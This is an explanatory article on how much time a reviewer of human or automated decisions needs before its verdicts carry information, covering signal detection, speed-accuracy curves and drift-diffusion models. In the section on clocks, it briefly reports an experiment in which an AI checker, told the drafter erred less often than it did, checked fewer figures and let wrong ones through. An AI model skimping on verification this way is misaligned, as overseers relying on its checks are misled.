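# How much time a review needs to add information: speed, accuracy and default approval

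## What it means for a review to add information

A review is a second judgment on a proposal, which can be an answer, decision or action that a person or machine has put forward. For example, a senior doctor may countersign a junior doctor's reading of a scan, or an official may confirm a computer's refusal of a loan. The reviewer accepts or rejects the proposal before or after it takes effect. Organisations use reviews to catch mistakes, and legislators in many places now want people to review automated decisions in high-risk matters.

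A caseworker who has seven hours to review two hundred automated benefit decisions can spend an average of 126 seconds on each file. There will be two hundred verdicts by evening, however the caseworker uses that time. How long must the caseworker look at a file before the verdict carries any information about the case?

Timing reviews is not enough to show how long a review needs to add information. We also need to define when a verdict carries information, and there is an exact test for this that requires only two percentages.

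### Four outcomes and one test

The error rate, q, is the share of proposals that are wrong before review. Suppose q is 5%, so that out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 95 of the right ones.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal is wrong | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Proposal is right | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correct acceptances) | 950 |

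(Textbooks call the fourth outcome a "correct rejection", because their observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. For a reviewer looking for errors, it is a correct acceptance.)

The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right proposals that the reviewer rejects, here 95 out of 950, or 0.10. The miss rate is 1 − h and the correct-acceptance rate is 1 − f, so h and f fully describe performance on a yes-or-no task, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

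Either verdict gives someone who sees only the verdict good reason to revise their estimate of whether a proposal is wrong. Before the review, each proposal had a 5% chance of being wrong. Of the 865 that the reviewer accepted, 10 are wrong (1.2%), and of the 135 rejected, 40 are wrong (about 30%).

A reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong proposals and 60% of the right ones adds no information. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, this reviewer rejects 600, including 30 wrong ones, and accepts 400, including 20 wrong ones. Both groups are 5% wrong, so an outsider learns nothing from the decision about whether a proposal is wrong. Rejecting 60% of the proposals at random would produce the same result on average, in less time.

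By Bayes' theorem, a rejection multiplies the odds that the proposal is wrong by h/f, and an acceptance multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f). For the first reviewer, those factors are 8 and 0.22. Both factors equal one exactly when h equals f, so a review adds information only if h differs from f.

"Differs" includes the unusual case in which h is lower than f, meaning that the reviewer rejects right proposals more often than wrong ones. Such a review is still informative, because anyone who knows about the pattern can reverse the verdicts. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, attribute a reliable result of this kind to deception or a very poor decision rule. Stanislaw and Todorov add two other causes, sampling error and people mixing up the response buttons.

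The test does not measure effort. A caseworker may read every line of a file and still reject right and wrong decisions at the same rate, because the mistake is in a database the caseworker never sees. The test also does not use the overall agreement rate (the share of proposals the reviewer accepts), because that rate alone cannot show whether h and f differ.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

These rates come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer decides from noisy evidence whether something is there. Its vocabulary appears to date from the Second World War, when crews had to decide whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine. Engineers worked out the mathematics for radio receivers, and psychologists extended it to human observers in 1954. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) tell this history in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*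 and credit a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets with spreading the theory through psychology.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with the example of someone who may be walking towards you on a foggy street. You hear a sound like footsteps and see a faint outline, and your brain combines them into a single strength of evidence, which is higher on average when a person is there but varies from one occasion to the next. A reviewer is in much the same position. Wrong proposals tend to look more suspicious than right ones, though some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look odd. If you plot how suspicious the proposals look, with separate curves for right and wrong ones, you get two overlapping bell curves.

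Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of those curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the reviewer with h = 0.80 and f = 0.10, z(h) is 0.84 and z(f) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. For the weighted coin, h and f are both 0.60, so d′ is zero. Given one right proposal and one wrong one, the first reviewer should in theory identify the wrong one about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for a reviewer with a d′ of zero.

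The criterion is how much evidence of error the reviewer demands before rejecting. It can be drawn as a line across the two curves, with the reviewer rejecting everything on the more suspicious side. A stricter reviewer demands less evidence, which raises both h and f. If the reviewer's sensitivity stays fixed as the criterion varies, the pairs of h and f trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), with f on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical. On the diagonal, h equals f and d′ is zero. The more sensitive the reviewer, the further the curve bows away from the diagonal towards the top left corner, where the reviewer catches every error and rejects no correct proposals.

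To reach the most correct verdicts, a reviewer should reject a proposal only if the evidence is more than (1 − q)/q times as likely to come from a wrong proposal as from a right one. Landy gives this rule, as do Ashby and Wenger. When q, the share of proposals that are wrong, is 5%, the ratio is 19. Under this rule, the hit rate of the reviewer with a d′ of 2.1 drops to about 0.37 and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.007. Out of a thousand proposals, the reviewer rejects about 19 of the 50 wrong ones and 7 of the 950 right ones, and accepts more than 97% of the total.

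From a distance this looks like someone who has stopped reading. Yet the sensitivity is what it was before, and a rejection from this reviewer is very strong evidence of a mistake. The weighted coin, meanwhile, rejects 30 of the 50 wrong proposals. It is far stricter, it stops more errors, and it knows nothing. (Real observers seldom follow the rule all the way. Landy reports that when errors are rare or the stakes lopsided, people shift their criterion in the right direction but typically not as far as the theory recommends.)

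Confusing the two quantities leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because their criterion has changed rather than because tiredness makes them see less well, and a remedy designed for one cause would fail against the other. Similarly, radiologists in the 1940s classified the same X-rays differently, partly because they demanded different amounts of evidence.

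In a recent experiment, AI reviewers became stricter but hardly any better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The models always saw the customer review that exposed the violation, but the account of how the recommendation had supposedly been checked varied from none at all to a long step-by-step one. In the condition where the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, models given no account rejected 99% of the wrong recommendations and 39% of the right ones. With a detailed account, they rejected practically all of the wrong ones and 60% of the right ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d′, which measures how well the models separated right from wrong, stayed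 between about 2.3 and 2.7. The exact d′ values should be treated with some caution because z climbs steeply as a rate approaches 100%, but the 21-point rise in false alarms is clear.

### Measuring the two rates

To compute h and f, someone has to know which proposals were wrong, and wrong proposals are often scarce. A reviewer who catches eight errors out of eight has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so eight out of eight becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 0.94. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this correction to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. The paper also warns against scoring only hits, because a candidate who objects to everything would get full marks. It suggests putting true but surprising statements alongside the false ones and counting objections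 to both.

The statistic d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as the more doubtful assumption. If the widths differ, d′ changes when the criterion moves, even though the reviewer can tell right from wrong as well as before. Comparing h with f needs no assumption about the curves, which is a good reason to treat that comparison as the basic test and d′ as a convenient scale.

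Sorting proposals into right and wrong can be the hardest part. Parasuraman and colleagues give an example from air traffic control, where the rules define a conflict at low altitude as two aircraft within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller watching many climbing and descending aircraft may reasonably treat a pair eight miles apart as an urgent problem, even though this is a false alarm under the rule. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people overseeing AI. They meet the same difficulty with unfair decisions, because someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the unfair outputs a reviewer caught. Two organisations with different standards could compute different values of h and f for the same reviewer.

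### Adding information and improving the outcome

The reviewer with h = 0.80 and f = 0.10 correctly rejects 40 of the thousand proposals and correctly accepts 855, for a total of 895 correct verdicts. Accepting every proposal unread would have been correct 950 times. If each rejection is final, the review reduces the number of correct verdicts by 55, even though it is informative.

Suppose instead that a rejection sends the file to a specialist. The specialist receives 135 files containing 40 of the 50 errors, so the same verdicts now help a great deal. Whether a review improves the outcome depends on what happens after a rejection and on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm, and h and f measure neither. An outcome can also improve without any information from the reviewer, since a proposer who expects a second signature may take more care, which lowers q.

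The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has warned that adding a human to an automated decision process does not in itself produce better results.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied a version of this problem in settings such as cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts an operator who then confirms or overrules it. They modelled the alarm and operator as one detection system, with each receiving a noisy version of partly the same information. Designers normally tuned the alarm to perform as well as possible on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance from the pair, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator's way of monitoring interacts with the alarm's threshold.

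In any kind of review, a reviewer who relies on the same evidence as the proposer will tend to find a wrong proposal convincing for the same reason the proposer did. The relevant d′ measures how well the reviewer separates this proposer's errors from this proposer's correct answers, and a good proposer's errors are hard to detect. A doctor who is excellent at reading scans may therefore have a modest d′ when reviewing another excellent doctor's readings.

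### Which clock?

"Review time" can refer to three different durations. Suppose a file enters a caseworker's queue at 9:00 a.m. on Monday. The caseworker opens it at 2:00 p.m. on Tuesday, takes a three-minute phone call with the file on the screen, and clicks "accept" at 2:04. The file was in the queue for 29 hours and 4 minutes, and the caseworker responded four minutes after opening it but paid attention to it for one minute at most.

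Time in the queue mostly reflects staffing. Time until the response, which software usually logs and psychologists usually measure, combines several processes. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the use of response times back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who stimulated a frog's nerve at two distances from the muscle and compared the delays before the muscle contracted. Each delay included several processes, so he needed the difference between them to isolate the speed of the nerve. A reviewer's response time likewise includes moving a hand to the button, which matters in a half-second judgment but hardly at all in the review of a contract.

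Response time also depends on when the reviewer chooses to stop looking and answer. Heitz calls the evidence needed to answer a "decision criterion", but "decision threshold" is a safer name because "criterion" in signal detection theory refers to how readily the reviewer rejects.

Whether a review adds information depends on what the reviewer attends to. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) separates the minutes a worker spends instructing an AI tool, waiting for it and checking its draft. He imagines two analysts who each receive an AI-written brief with figures from company filings. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Both gave the brief their attention, but only the first consulted something that could expose a wrong figure. Lijo also ran an experiment with an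 AI model as the checker. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

The review time that matters, then, is the time the caseworker spends on the details in the file that distinguish a right decision from a wrong one. The log doesn't record this directly, but if the caseworker has not seen the file before, it is at most the four minutes between opening the file and clicking.

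## How accuracy grows with time, and when it starts

A reviewer who answers the instant a file opens cannot be responding to anything in it. With more time, the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) rises above zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it stops improving. Psychologists plot sensitivity against the time allowed and call the result a speed-accuracy curve. They have mostly measured it for judgments that take a few seconds at most, such as which way a striped patch leans or whether a sentence makes sense.

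### The curve and its three parameters

The usual equation comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren:

d′(t) = λ[1 − exp(−β(t − δ))] for t > δ, and d′(t) = 0 before that

The time t runs from when the item appears to when the reviewer answers. The minimum informative time, δ, is when sensitivity starts to rise above zero. A reviewer who answers sooner rejects right and wrong proposals at the same rate. The asymptote, λ, is the sensitivity a reviewer reaches when more time no longer helps. The rate, β, determines how quickly sensitivity approaches λ. After δ, the gap between them shrinks by 63% every 1/β seconds.

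People can differ only in β, the rate at which accuracy improves with time. Heitz describes an experiment in which he and Randall Engle asked people to identify the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH, with deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working-memory scores both performed at about chance in their fastest answers and were about equally accurate when they had enough time. In between, the high scorers improved faster.

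The equation is a convenient description rather than a law. *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic* (Pew, 1969) found that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rose linearly with response time. If so, each extra tenth of a second multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the odds rise without limit. Wickelgren offered his equation only as an example and wrote that "no one knows the correct mathematical form" (quoted in Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues, 2014, *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*).

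### Making people answer at a tone

The first evidence that the accuracy of a choice varies with its speed dates from 1911, according to Heitz. The psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by response time and found an orderly relationship with accuracy. Experimenters still usually tell participants to be both fast and accurate. These goals conflict, and each participant decides privately how to balance them, so a longer average response time may only mean that someone was being careful.

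Average accuracy and average time together are not enough to determine how accuracy grows with time. In *Parallel Processing in Visual Search Asymmetry*, Dosher, Han and Lu (2004) take two hypothetical conditions, one faster and more accurate than the other, and draw four different pairs of speed-accuracy curves through the same two points. The conditions could differ only in the maximum accuracy (λ), only in how fast accuracy approaches that maximum (β), only in when accuracy starts to rise (δ), or in all three.

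The response-signal method, which Reed developed in 1973, gets around the problem by letting the experimenter decide when people answer. Carrasco, Giordano and McElree (2006) used it in *Attention speeds processing across eccentricity*. An observer stares at a dot while up to eight striped patches appear briefly around it. One patch, the target, leans 30 degrees to the left or right. A tone sounds at one of seven delays, between 40 milliseconds and 2 seconds after the patches appear, and the observer must press "left" or "right" within 350 milliseconds. Because observers cannot predict the delay, they have to approach every trial in the same way. After thousands of trials, the researchers calculate d′ for each delay, add the average reaction time to the delay, and fit the curve to the results.

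Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015), in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, adapted the method to spoken sentences. Five students heard sentences like "The book ripped", which is acceptable, and "The book laughed", which is not. In longer versions, one or two clauses separated "book" from its verb, as in "The book that the editor who quit the journal admired ripped". Tones sounded every 350 milliseconds for about five seconds, starting just before the last word. The students pressed a key at every tone, or both keys while undecided, and could change their minds at any time. Each sentence therefore gives a curve of responses over time instead of a single point.

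| Judgment | δ (seconds) | 1/β (seconds) | λ (in d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does the odd patch lean? (Carrasco and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.62 with one patch, 1.36 with eight |
| Same question, but only a combination of two features marks the target | 0.31 | 0.08 with one patch, 0.19 with eight | 1.71 with one patch, 1.22 with eight |
| Is the sentence acceptable? Verb right after subject (Johns and colleagues) | 0.83 | 1.21 | 3.90 |
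| One clause in between | 1.22 | 1.21 | 2.69 |
| Two clauses in between | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.49 |

(The patch values are for targets close to the centre of gaze, with no hint about where to look. They include the time it takes to move a finger. The asymptotes partly reflect the experimenters' choices, since they adjusted the contrast of the patches to keep the task from being too easy.)

The sentence results show why λ matters. A second clause between subject and verb didn't slow the students down any further, but it cut their asymptote from 2.69 to 1.49. At that level, a listener who wrongly rejects 10% of the good sentences will catch only about 58% of the bad ones, however long they think. The students' individual asymptotes for the longest sentences ranged widely, from 0.43 to 2.36.

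Knowing where to look can raise the asymptote as well as save time. When Carrasco and colleagues flashed a small circle next to the target's position just before the target appeared, the starting time δ in the simpler task fell from 298 to 259 milliseconds. With eight patches on the screen, the asymptote λ rose from 1.36 to 1.92.

Some published curves are weaker evidence about when judgments become informative. Dillon, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, estimated δ at between 0.58 and 0.75 seconds for written Mandarin sentences. However, readers accepted 47% of one set of sentences intended to be unacceptable, so the researchers calculated sensitivity from hits alone, without subtracting false alarms. A curve calculated this way can rise merely because readers become more willing to say yes. The study's control sentences help in comparing types of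 sentence, but they don't establish the value of δ.

Experimenters can also limit how long people look but let them answer when they like. Wu, Egeth and Flombaum (2025), in *The (sometimes slow and sometimes fast) time course of information acquisition*, show a search display for a varying time and then ask participants to put a cursor where they think the target was. However, thinking can continue after looking stops. Dosher and colleagues note that visual information may remain available for a quarter to half a second after a brief display disappears, and a caseworker can keep thinking about a file for much longer than that after closing it.

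### Three minimum times

Suppose a reviewer has a δ of 0.5 seconds, a β of 1 per second and a λ of 3. After 1 second, d′ is 3 × (1 − e^−0.5), or about 1.2. It reaches 2.3 after 2 seconds and 2.9 after 4 seconds. If the reviewer rejects 10% of right proposals at each of these times, they catch about 46% of wrong proposals after 1 second, 85% after 2 and 95% after 4.

The time this reviewer needs depends on the accuracy required. Half a second is enough to do better than chance. Catching 80% of errors while rejecting 10% of correct proposals requires a d′ of about 2.1, which takes 1.7 seconds. Getting within 5% of the asymptote takes 3.5 seconds, seven times as long as getting above chance.

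The reviewer may also never reach the useful level. If λ were 1.5 instead of 3, the reviewer would still start to do better than chance at half a second, but would never reach 2.1.

Even the moment when judgments first become informative is less definite than the equation implies. Ivanoff and colleagues had students press a left or right key to show which of two symbols had appeared. For one group, d′ was about 0.2 when the tone came after 60 or 120 milliseconds, 0.9 at 240, 1.7 at 360 and 2.9 at 960. An S-shaped curve fitted the results slightly better than Wickelgren's. Such a curve rises gently from the outset and has no exact δ, so the earliest time at which an experimenter can detect sensitivity depends partly on the number of trials.

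The same experiment showed that hurried answers can systematically reflect the wrong feature. The students were supposed to ignore which side of the screen the symbol appeared on, but they alternated between this task and another in which they had to press the key on the symbol's side. At the earliest tone, their d′ for the symbol's side was 1.0, five times their d′ for which symbol it was. This tendency to press the key nearest the symbol had almost disappeared by 360 milliseconds. A hurried reviewer might similarly react to a file's length or layout, giving verdicts that are far from random but don't indicate whether the decision is right.

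### Fast guesses

The fast-guess model, which Ollman proposed in 1966, is a simpler explanation for why hurried people make more mistakes. In this model, a person either guesses immediately or makes a full judgment that always takes about the same time. Time pressure only changes how often they guess. As guesses become more common, average time and average accuracy fall together in a straight line, even though full judgments are no quicker or less accurate.

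Suppose the caseworker who averages 126 seconds on each of 200 files accepts 120 of them after two seconds each, without reading them, and spends 312 seconds on each of the other 80, picked at random. If a full review catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of right decisions, the hit rate across all 200 files is 32% and the false-alarm rate is 4%, for a d′ of about 1.3. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of a two-minute review, because no file was reviewed for close to two minutes. The example shows only that a review of about five minutes has a d′ of 2.1 and that two seconds adds no information.

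The fast-guess model predicts that full judgments take the same time however much people hurry. Yellott's *Correction for fast guessing and the speed-accuracy tradeoff in choice reaction time* (1971) reports three experiments in which the estimated time for full judgments stayed almost constant, as predicted, while accuracy ranged from chance to near-perfect. But Heitz points out that Yellott's task, telling colours apart, may have been so easy that people could only beat the deadlines by guessing. In 1972, Swensson asked people which of two tilted rectangles was longer. When the difference was obvious, people either guessed or judged accurately, as the model predicts, but when it was subtle, accuracy still varied with response time after Swensson had removed the likely guesses.

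The model also implies that wrong answers are faster on average than right ones, which is true in some experiments and false in others. Reed's 1973 experiment tested the model more directly by making people wait for the display to disappear before they answered, so they could not save time by guessing early. Accuracy still varied with the time they had. Meyer and Irwin's *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action* describes a refinement in which people answer whenever they like on most trials, but a signal sometimes makes them answer sooner. The analysis treats each answer as the result of a race between normal thinking and guessing, and estimates how much people had worked out when the signal came.

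So people do guess when hurried, but their real judgments also improve with time. Most researchers now favour models in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to answer. But the smooth curve alone doesn't prove that each judgment improves gradually. Dosher and colleagues note that it could also come from judgments that jump from nothing to complete at different times.

A log of the caseworker's individual review times would show two clusters that the average hides. Comparing the accuracy of quick and slow reviews is riskier, because people may spend longest on the files they find most confusing. Heitz simulated an experiment in which accuracy rose from 50% to 90% as the deadline lengthened. Within any one deadline, slower answers could be more or less accurate than faster ones, depending only on whether errors tended to be quick or slow. Measuring the effect of extra time therefore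 requires someone other than the reviewer to decide how much time each file gets.

### From seconds to minutes

None of these values can simply be scaled up to a benefit file or a contract, partly because the sentence experiments leave out most of the reading. Dillon and colleagues showed one word every 600 milliseconds and started timing at the last one, so a ten-word sentence would already have taken 5.4 seconds. With a long document, reading may take up most of the review.

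Longer reviews also consist of many separate checks, and it matters whether these are done one at a time or together. Dosher and colleagues show that if people examine items one at a time, the speed-accuracy curve rises more slowly for twelve items than for four. Their participants turned out to be examining all the letters in a display at once, but a reviewer can't check every figure in a report against its source that way.

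Suppose a report has nine figures, one of them wrong, and a reviewer takes 30 seconds to check each figure and never makes a mistake. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the figures, the reviewer will have found it in a third of such reports after 90 seconds and in all of them after four and a half minutes. The hit rate rises in nine equal steps and doesn't slow down as it does in Wickelgren's curve. If the error is always in the last figure, the reviewer finds nothing in the first four minutes. The minimum informative time for the same report and reviewer could therefore be 30 seconds or four and a half minutes, depending on where the error is.

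Measuring such curves directly would be a lot of work, but possible. Carrasco and colleagues put each of their three observers through 26,880 trials. Reviewing that many files at four minutes each would take one person almost 1,800 hours. The repeated tones that Johns and colleagues used are more practical. Their students judged 384 sentences each, and reviewing that many files would take under 26 hours. Reviewers would give a provisional verdict every 30 seconds, on files whose correct outcome the experimenter already knew. The main drawback is that giving repeated verdicts might change how people read.

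## Gathering evidence up to a threshold under a deadline

In the experiments with tones, the experimenter decides when people answer, but a caseworker with two hundred files and seven hours has to decide when to stop on each file. The standard mathematical account of how people decide that they have seen enough grew out of quality control. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently worked out how to choose between two hypotheses with as few samples as possible. The tester takes one sample at a time, keeps a running total of the evidence, and stops as soon as the total is convincing in either direction, so the number of samples is not fixed beforehand.

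Psychologists later found that a continuous version of this procedure, the drift-diffusion model, describes how accurately and quickly people answer simple either-or questions. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out its mathematics in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*.

### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose that every moment spent on a proposal yields a little evidence about whether it is wrong. Evidence of an error counts as positive and evidence that all is well counts as negative. The running total, x, starts at zero, and over a short interval dt it changes by

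dx = v dt + s dW

The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds up. The total, x, drifts upwards at rate v for a wrong proposal and downwards at the same rate for a right one. The second term is noise, where dW is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt, and s sets how large the noise is. The reviewer rejects the proposal if x reaches +a and accepts it if x reaches −a, where a is the decision threshold. Because of the noise, x sometimes reaches the wrong threshold first.

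Two formulas follow:

probability of a correct verdict = 1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

(The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The decision time leaves out the fraction of a second that a person needs to take in the display and press a key.)

With v, s and a all equal to 1, the reviewer is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving the threshold to 0.5 lowers accuracy to 73% and the average time to 0.23 units. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 gives 98% accuracy and an average time of 1.93 units. The units could be seconds or minutes, depending on how quickly the material yields evidence.

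Each threshold corresponds to a level of confidence. A reviewer who stops at a = 1 is 88% sure, however long it took to get there. With a fixed threshold and a constant drift, slow verdicts are therefore as accurate as quick ones.

### When someone else sets the time

If the reviewer must answer at time T, thresholds drop out, and the best rule is to reject if the total is above zero. By then the total has a mean of vT for wrong proposals and −vT for right ones, with a standard deviation of s√T in both cases. This gives a sensitivity of

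d′ = 2(v/s)√T

Doubling sensitivity therefore takes four times as long. With v and s equal to 1, a reviewer on this schedule needs 1.39 units of time to reach 88% accuracy, nearly twice the average of 0.76 for a reviewer who can stop at will. The second reviewer is faster on average because they spend little time on cases that quickly look clear and save it for the others. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average than gathering evidence up to a threshold.

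A square-root curve never levels off, but measured speed-accuracy curves do. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff's 1978 version of the model explains this by letting the drift differ from case to case. If the drift for wrong proposals has a mean of v and a standard deviation of η, and the drift for right ones mirrors it, then

d′ = 2v√T/√(s² + η²T)

As T grows, d′ approaches 2v/η. If v, s and η all equal 1, d′ is 1.4 after one unit of time and 1.8 after four, and it never reaches 2. With these values, the drift points the wrong way in about 16% of cases, and extra time then only makes the reviewer more confident in the wrong verdict. A benefit claim supported by a well-forged payslip might be one such case.

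Forgetting can also produce a ceiling. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* (O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues, 2018) describes models in which old evidence leaks away as new evidence comes in, which limits the benefit of longer viewing. Taking notes would help a reviewer who has forgotten page 3 of a long file by page 40, but it would not reveal that the payslip was forged.

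### A habit of approving

A caseworker who has just accepted fifty files in a row may open the next one already expecting to accept it. In the model, the total then starts below zero, closer to the accept threshold, so that it takes less evidence to accept a proposal and more to reject it. From a starting point x₀, the probability of rejection is

[1 − exp(−2m(x₀ + a)/s²)]/[1 − exp(−4ma/s²)]

where m is v for wrong proposals and −v for right ones. With v, s and a equal to 1 and a start at −0.5, the reviewer rejects 64% of wrong proposals and 3% of right ones. Starting from zero, those figures would be 88% and 12%. Sensitivity barely changes, from a d′ of 2.4 to 2.2. As long as the reviewer can take as much time as each case needs, the habit mostly makes them more lenient.

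The habit adds far more errors when the deadline is short. The table shows the errors of two reviewers who must answer at a set time, one with a neutral start and one who starts at −0.5. Both have the same d′ at each time.

| Time allowed | d′ | Neutral start: wrong proposals accepted | Neutral start: right proposals rejected | Approving start: wrong proposals accepted | Approving start: right proposals rejected |
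|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 38% | 38% | 90% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 31% | 31% | 69% | 7% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 16% | 16% | 31% | 7% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

The starting point has little effect on the decision when the reviewer has four units of time, but decides nearly everything when the reviewer has a tenth of a unit. With a tenth of a unit, the approving reviewer lets through nine out of ten wrong proposals, but also rejects fewer correct ones than with a full unit. So an organisation that hears only from people whose correct proposals were rejected could cut review times drastically and get fewer complaints.

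Leaning towards acceptance can be reasonable, since most proposals are usually right. Suppose that 5% are wrong and that a reviewer stops once they are 88% sure. Before opening the file, the reviewer is already 95% sure that the proposal is right. This starting point is beyond the accept threshold, so under the model the reviewer should accept without looking. A review takes place only if the reviewer's threshold for accepting is higher than the base rate of correct proposals.

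### Why thresholds should fall

A fixed threshold works badly with a deadline, because some totals won't have reached it when time runs out. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out the best policy for someone who knows roughly when the deadline will come. Each time step brings one new piece of evidence and adds a penalty c. Missing the deadline adds a penalty d. Both are measured relative to the penalty for a wrong answer, and the best policy minimizes the expected total.

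Let p be the person's current probability that, say, the proposal is wrong. If they stop now, their risk of error is p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That risk is highest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1, where there is nothing left to learn and continuing is a waste. Frazier and Yu prove that continuing is worthwhile only within a single band of probabilities around the middle, if at all. They also prove that the band can only shrink as time passes, because each step of delay adds a penalty of at least c and brings the deadline closer. The edges of the band are the thresholds, which move towards each other and eventually meet. At that point the person should give whichever answer looks more likely.

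The proof requires that the deadline become more imminent as time passes, and that the penalty for missing it be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. Half is the average penalty for deciding by coin toss. If the penalty for lateness is smaller than that, an undecided person may do better to miss the deadline than to guess, and the band can widen instead. This might happen in an office where unfinished files wait until tomorrow.

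Uncertainty about the deadline should make the threshold fall earlier. People with a poor sense of time should therefore answer earlier and make more mistakes. Since a lower threshold means less confidence, answers given just before the deadline should be little better than guesses.

### Do people lower their thresholds?

*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) tested these predictions on ten people. Participants watched a cloud of dots, 16% of which moved together to the left or right, and reported the direction. They earned about one cent for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong or late one. With a deadline of 0.8 or 1 second, people answered faster, and their accuracy fell from 93–94% to 90%. But in the last 50 milliseconds before the deadline, they were still right 78% of the time at the shorter deadline and 76% at the longer one.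 People who were worse at reproducing time intervals did not start losing accuracy earlier.

The figures for last-moment answers are based on little data, especially at the longer deadline, where only four people gave enough such answers to be included. The prediction of pure guessing may also have been too strict, because accuracy never fell to 50% when Karşılar and colleagues simulated the best falling thresholds of the shape they had chosen.

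Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, found a very different result when 21 people judged moving dots with a deadline of 1.4 seconds. A correct answer earned half a cent, a wrong one cost half a cent, and a late one cost five cents. With the deadline, median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.8%. The typical participant was late only about once in 700 trials, although 39% of answers took longer than 1.4 seconds when there was no deadline. Under the deadline, accuracy fell so steeply with response time that the fitted curve reached 50.4% at 1.4 seconds, about what guessing would produce.

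Even at the response time where they did best, participants were less accurate under the deadline (84% against 90%), so their thresholds seem to have started lower as well as fallen over time. The best policy would have been to hold the threshold nearly steady and drop it sharply at the end, but participants lowered theirs in roughly a straight line from early on and were less accurate than the deadline allowed.

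Recordings of brain activity suggested that the threshold may stay fixed. Motor preparation for the chosen answer reached about the same level before every response, while a growing "urgency" signal seemed to raise preparation for both answers towards that level. This has the same effect on behaviour as a falling threshold, since less evidence is needed to respond as the signal grows.

The length of the deadline is a more likely explanation for the disagreement between the two experiments than the penalty for lateness. The penalty was heavier in the second experiment. Compared with a correct answer, Murphy's participants lost 5.5 times as much for a late answer as for a wrong one, whereas Karşılar's participants lost the same for both. But Murphy and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with a 1.5-second deadline and no explicit penalty for missing it, and accuracy at the deadline was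 again close to 50%. Karşılar and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to adjust their thresholds during a decision that takes less than a second.

### The case for fixed thresholds

Some researchers doubt that human thresholds fall at all. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (2017) points out that in most of these tasks the experimenter cannot see the evidence in the participant's head and has to infer the threshold from answers and response times. Slow answers can also be less accurate with a fixed threshold if the drift varies between cases, because cases with weak evidence take longer and go wrong more often. When Karşılar and colleagues simulated a fixed-threshold model with varying drift, they got a mild decline in accuracy much like the one in their data.

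In a large comparison, Hawkins and colleagues found that fixed thresholds with varying drift explained most human and monkey data sets better than falling thresholds did. O'Connell and colleagues are not persuaded, because the comparison penalised models for each extra parameter and the falling-threshold models had several. A second comparison equalised the number of parameters by leaving out some that account for real features of the data, such as fast errors. Neither comparison tested the simplest falling threshold, one that falls in a straight line.

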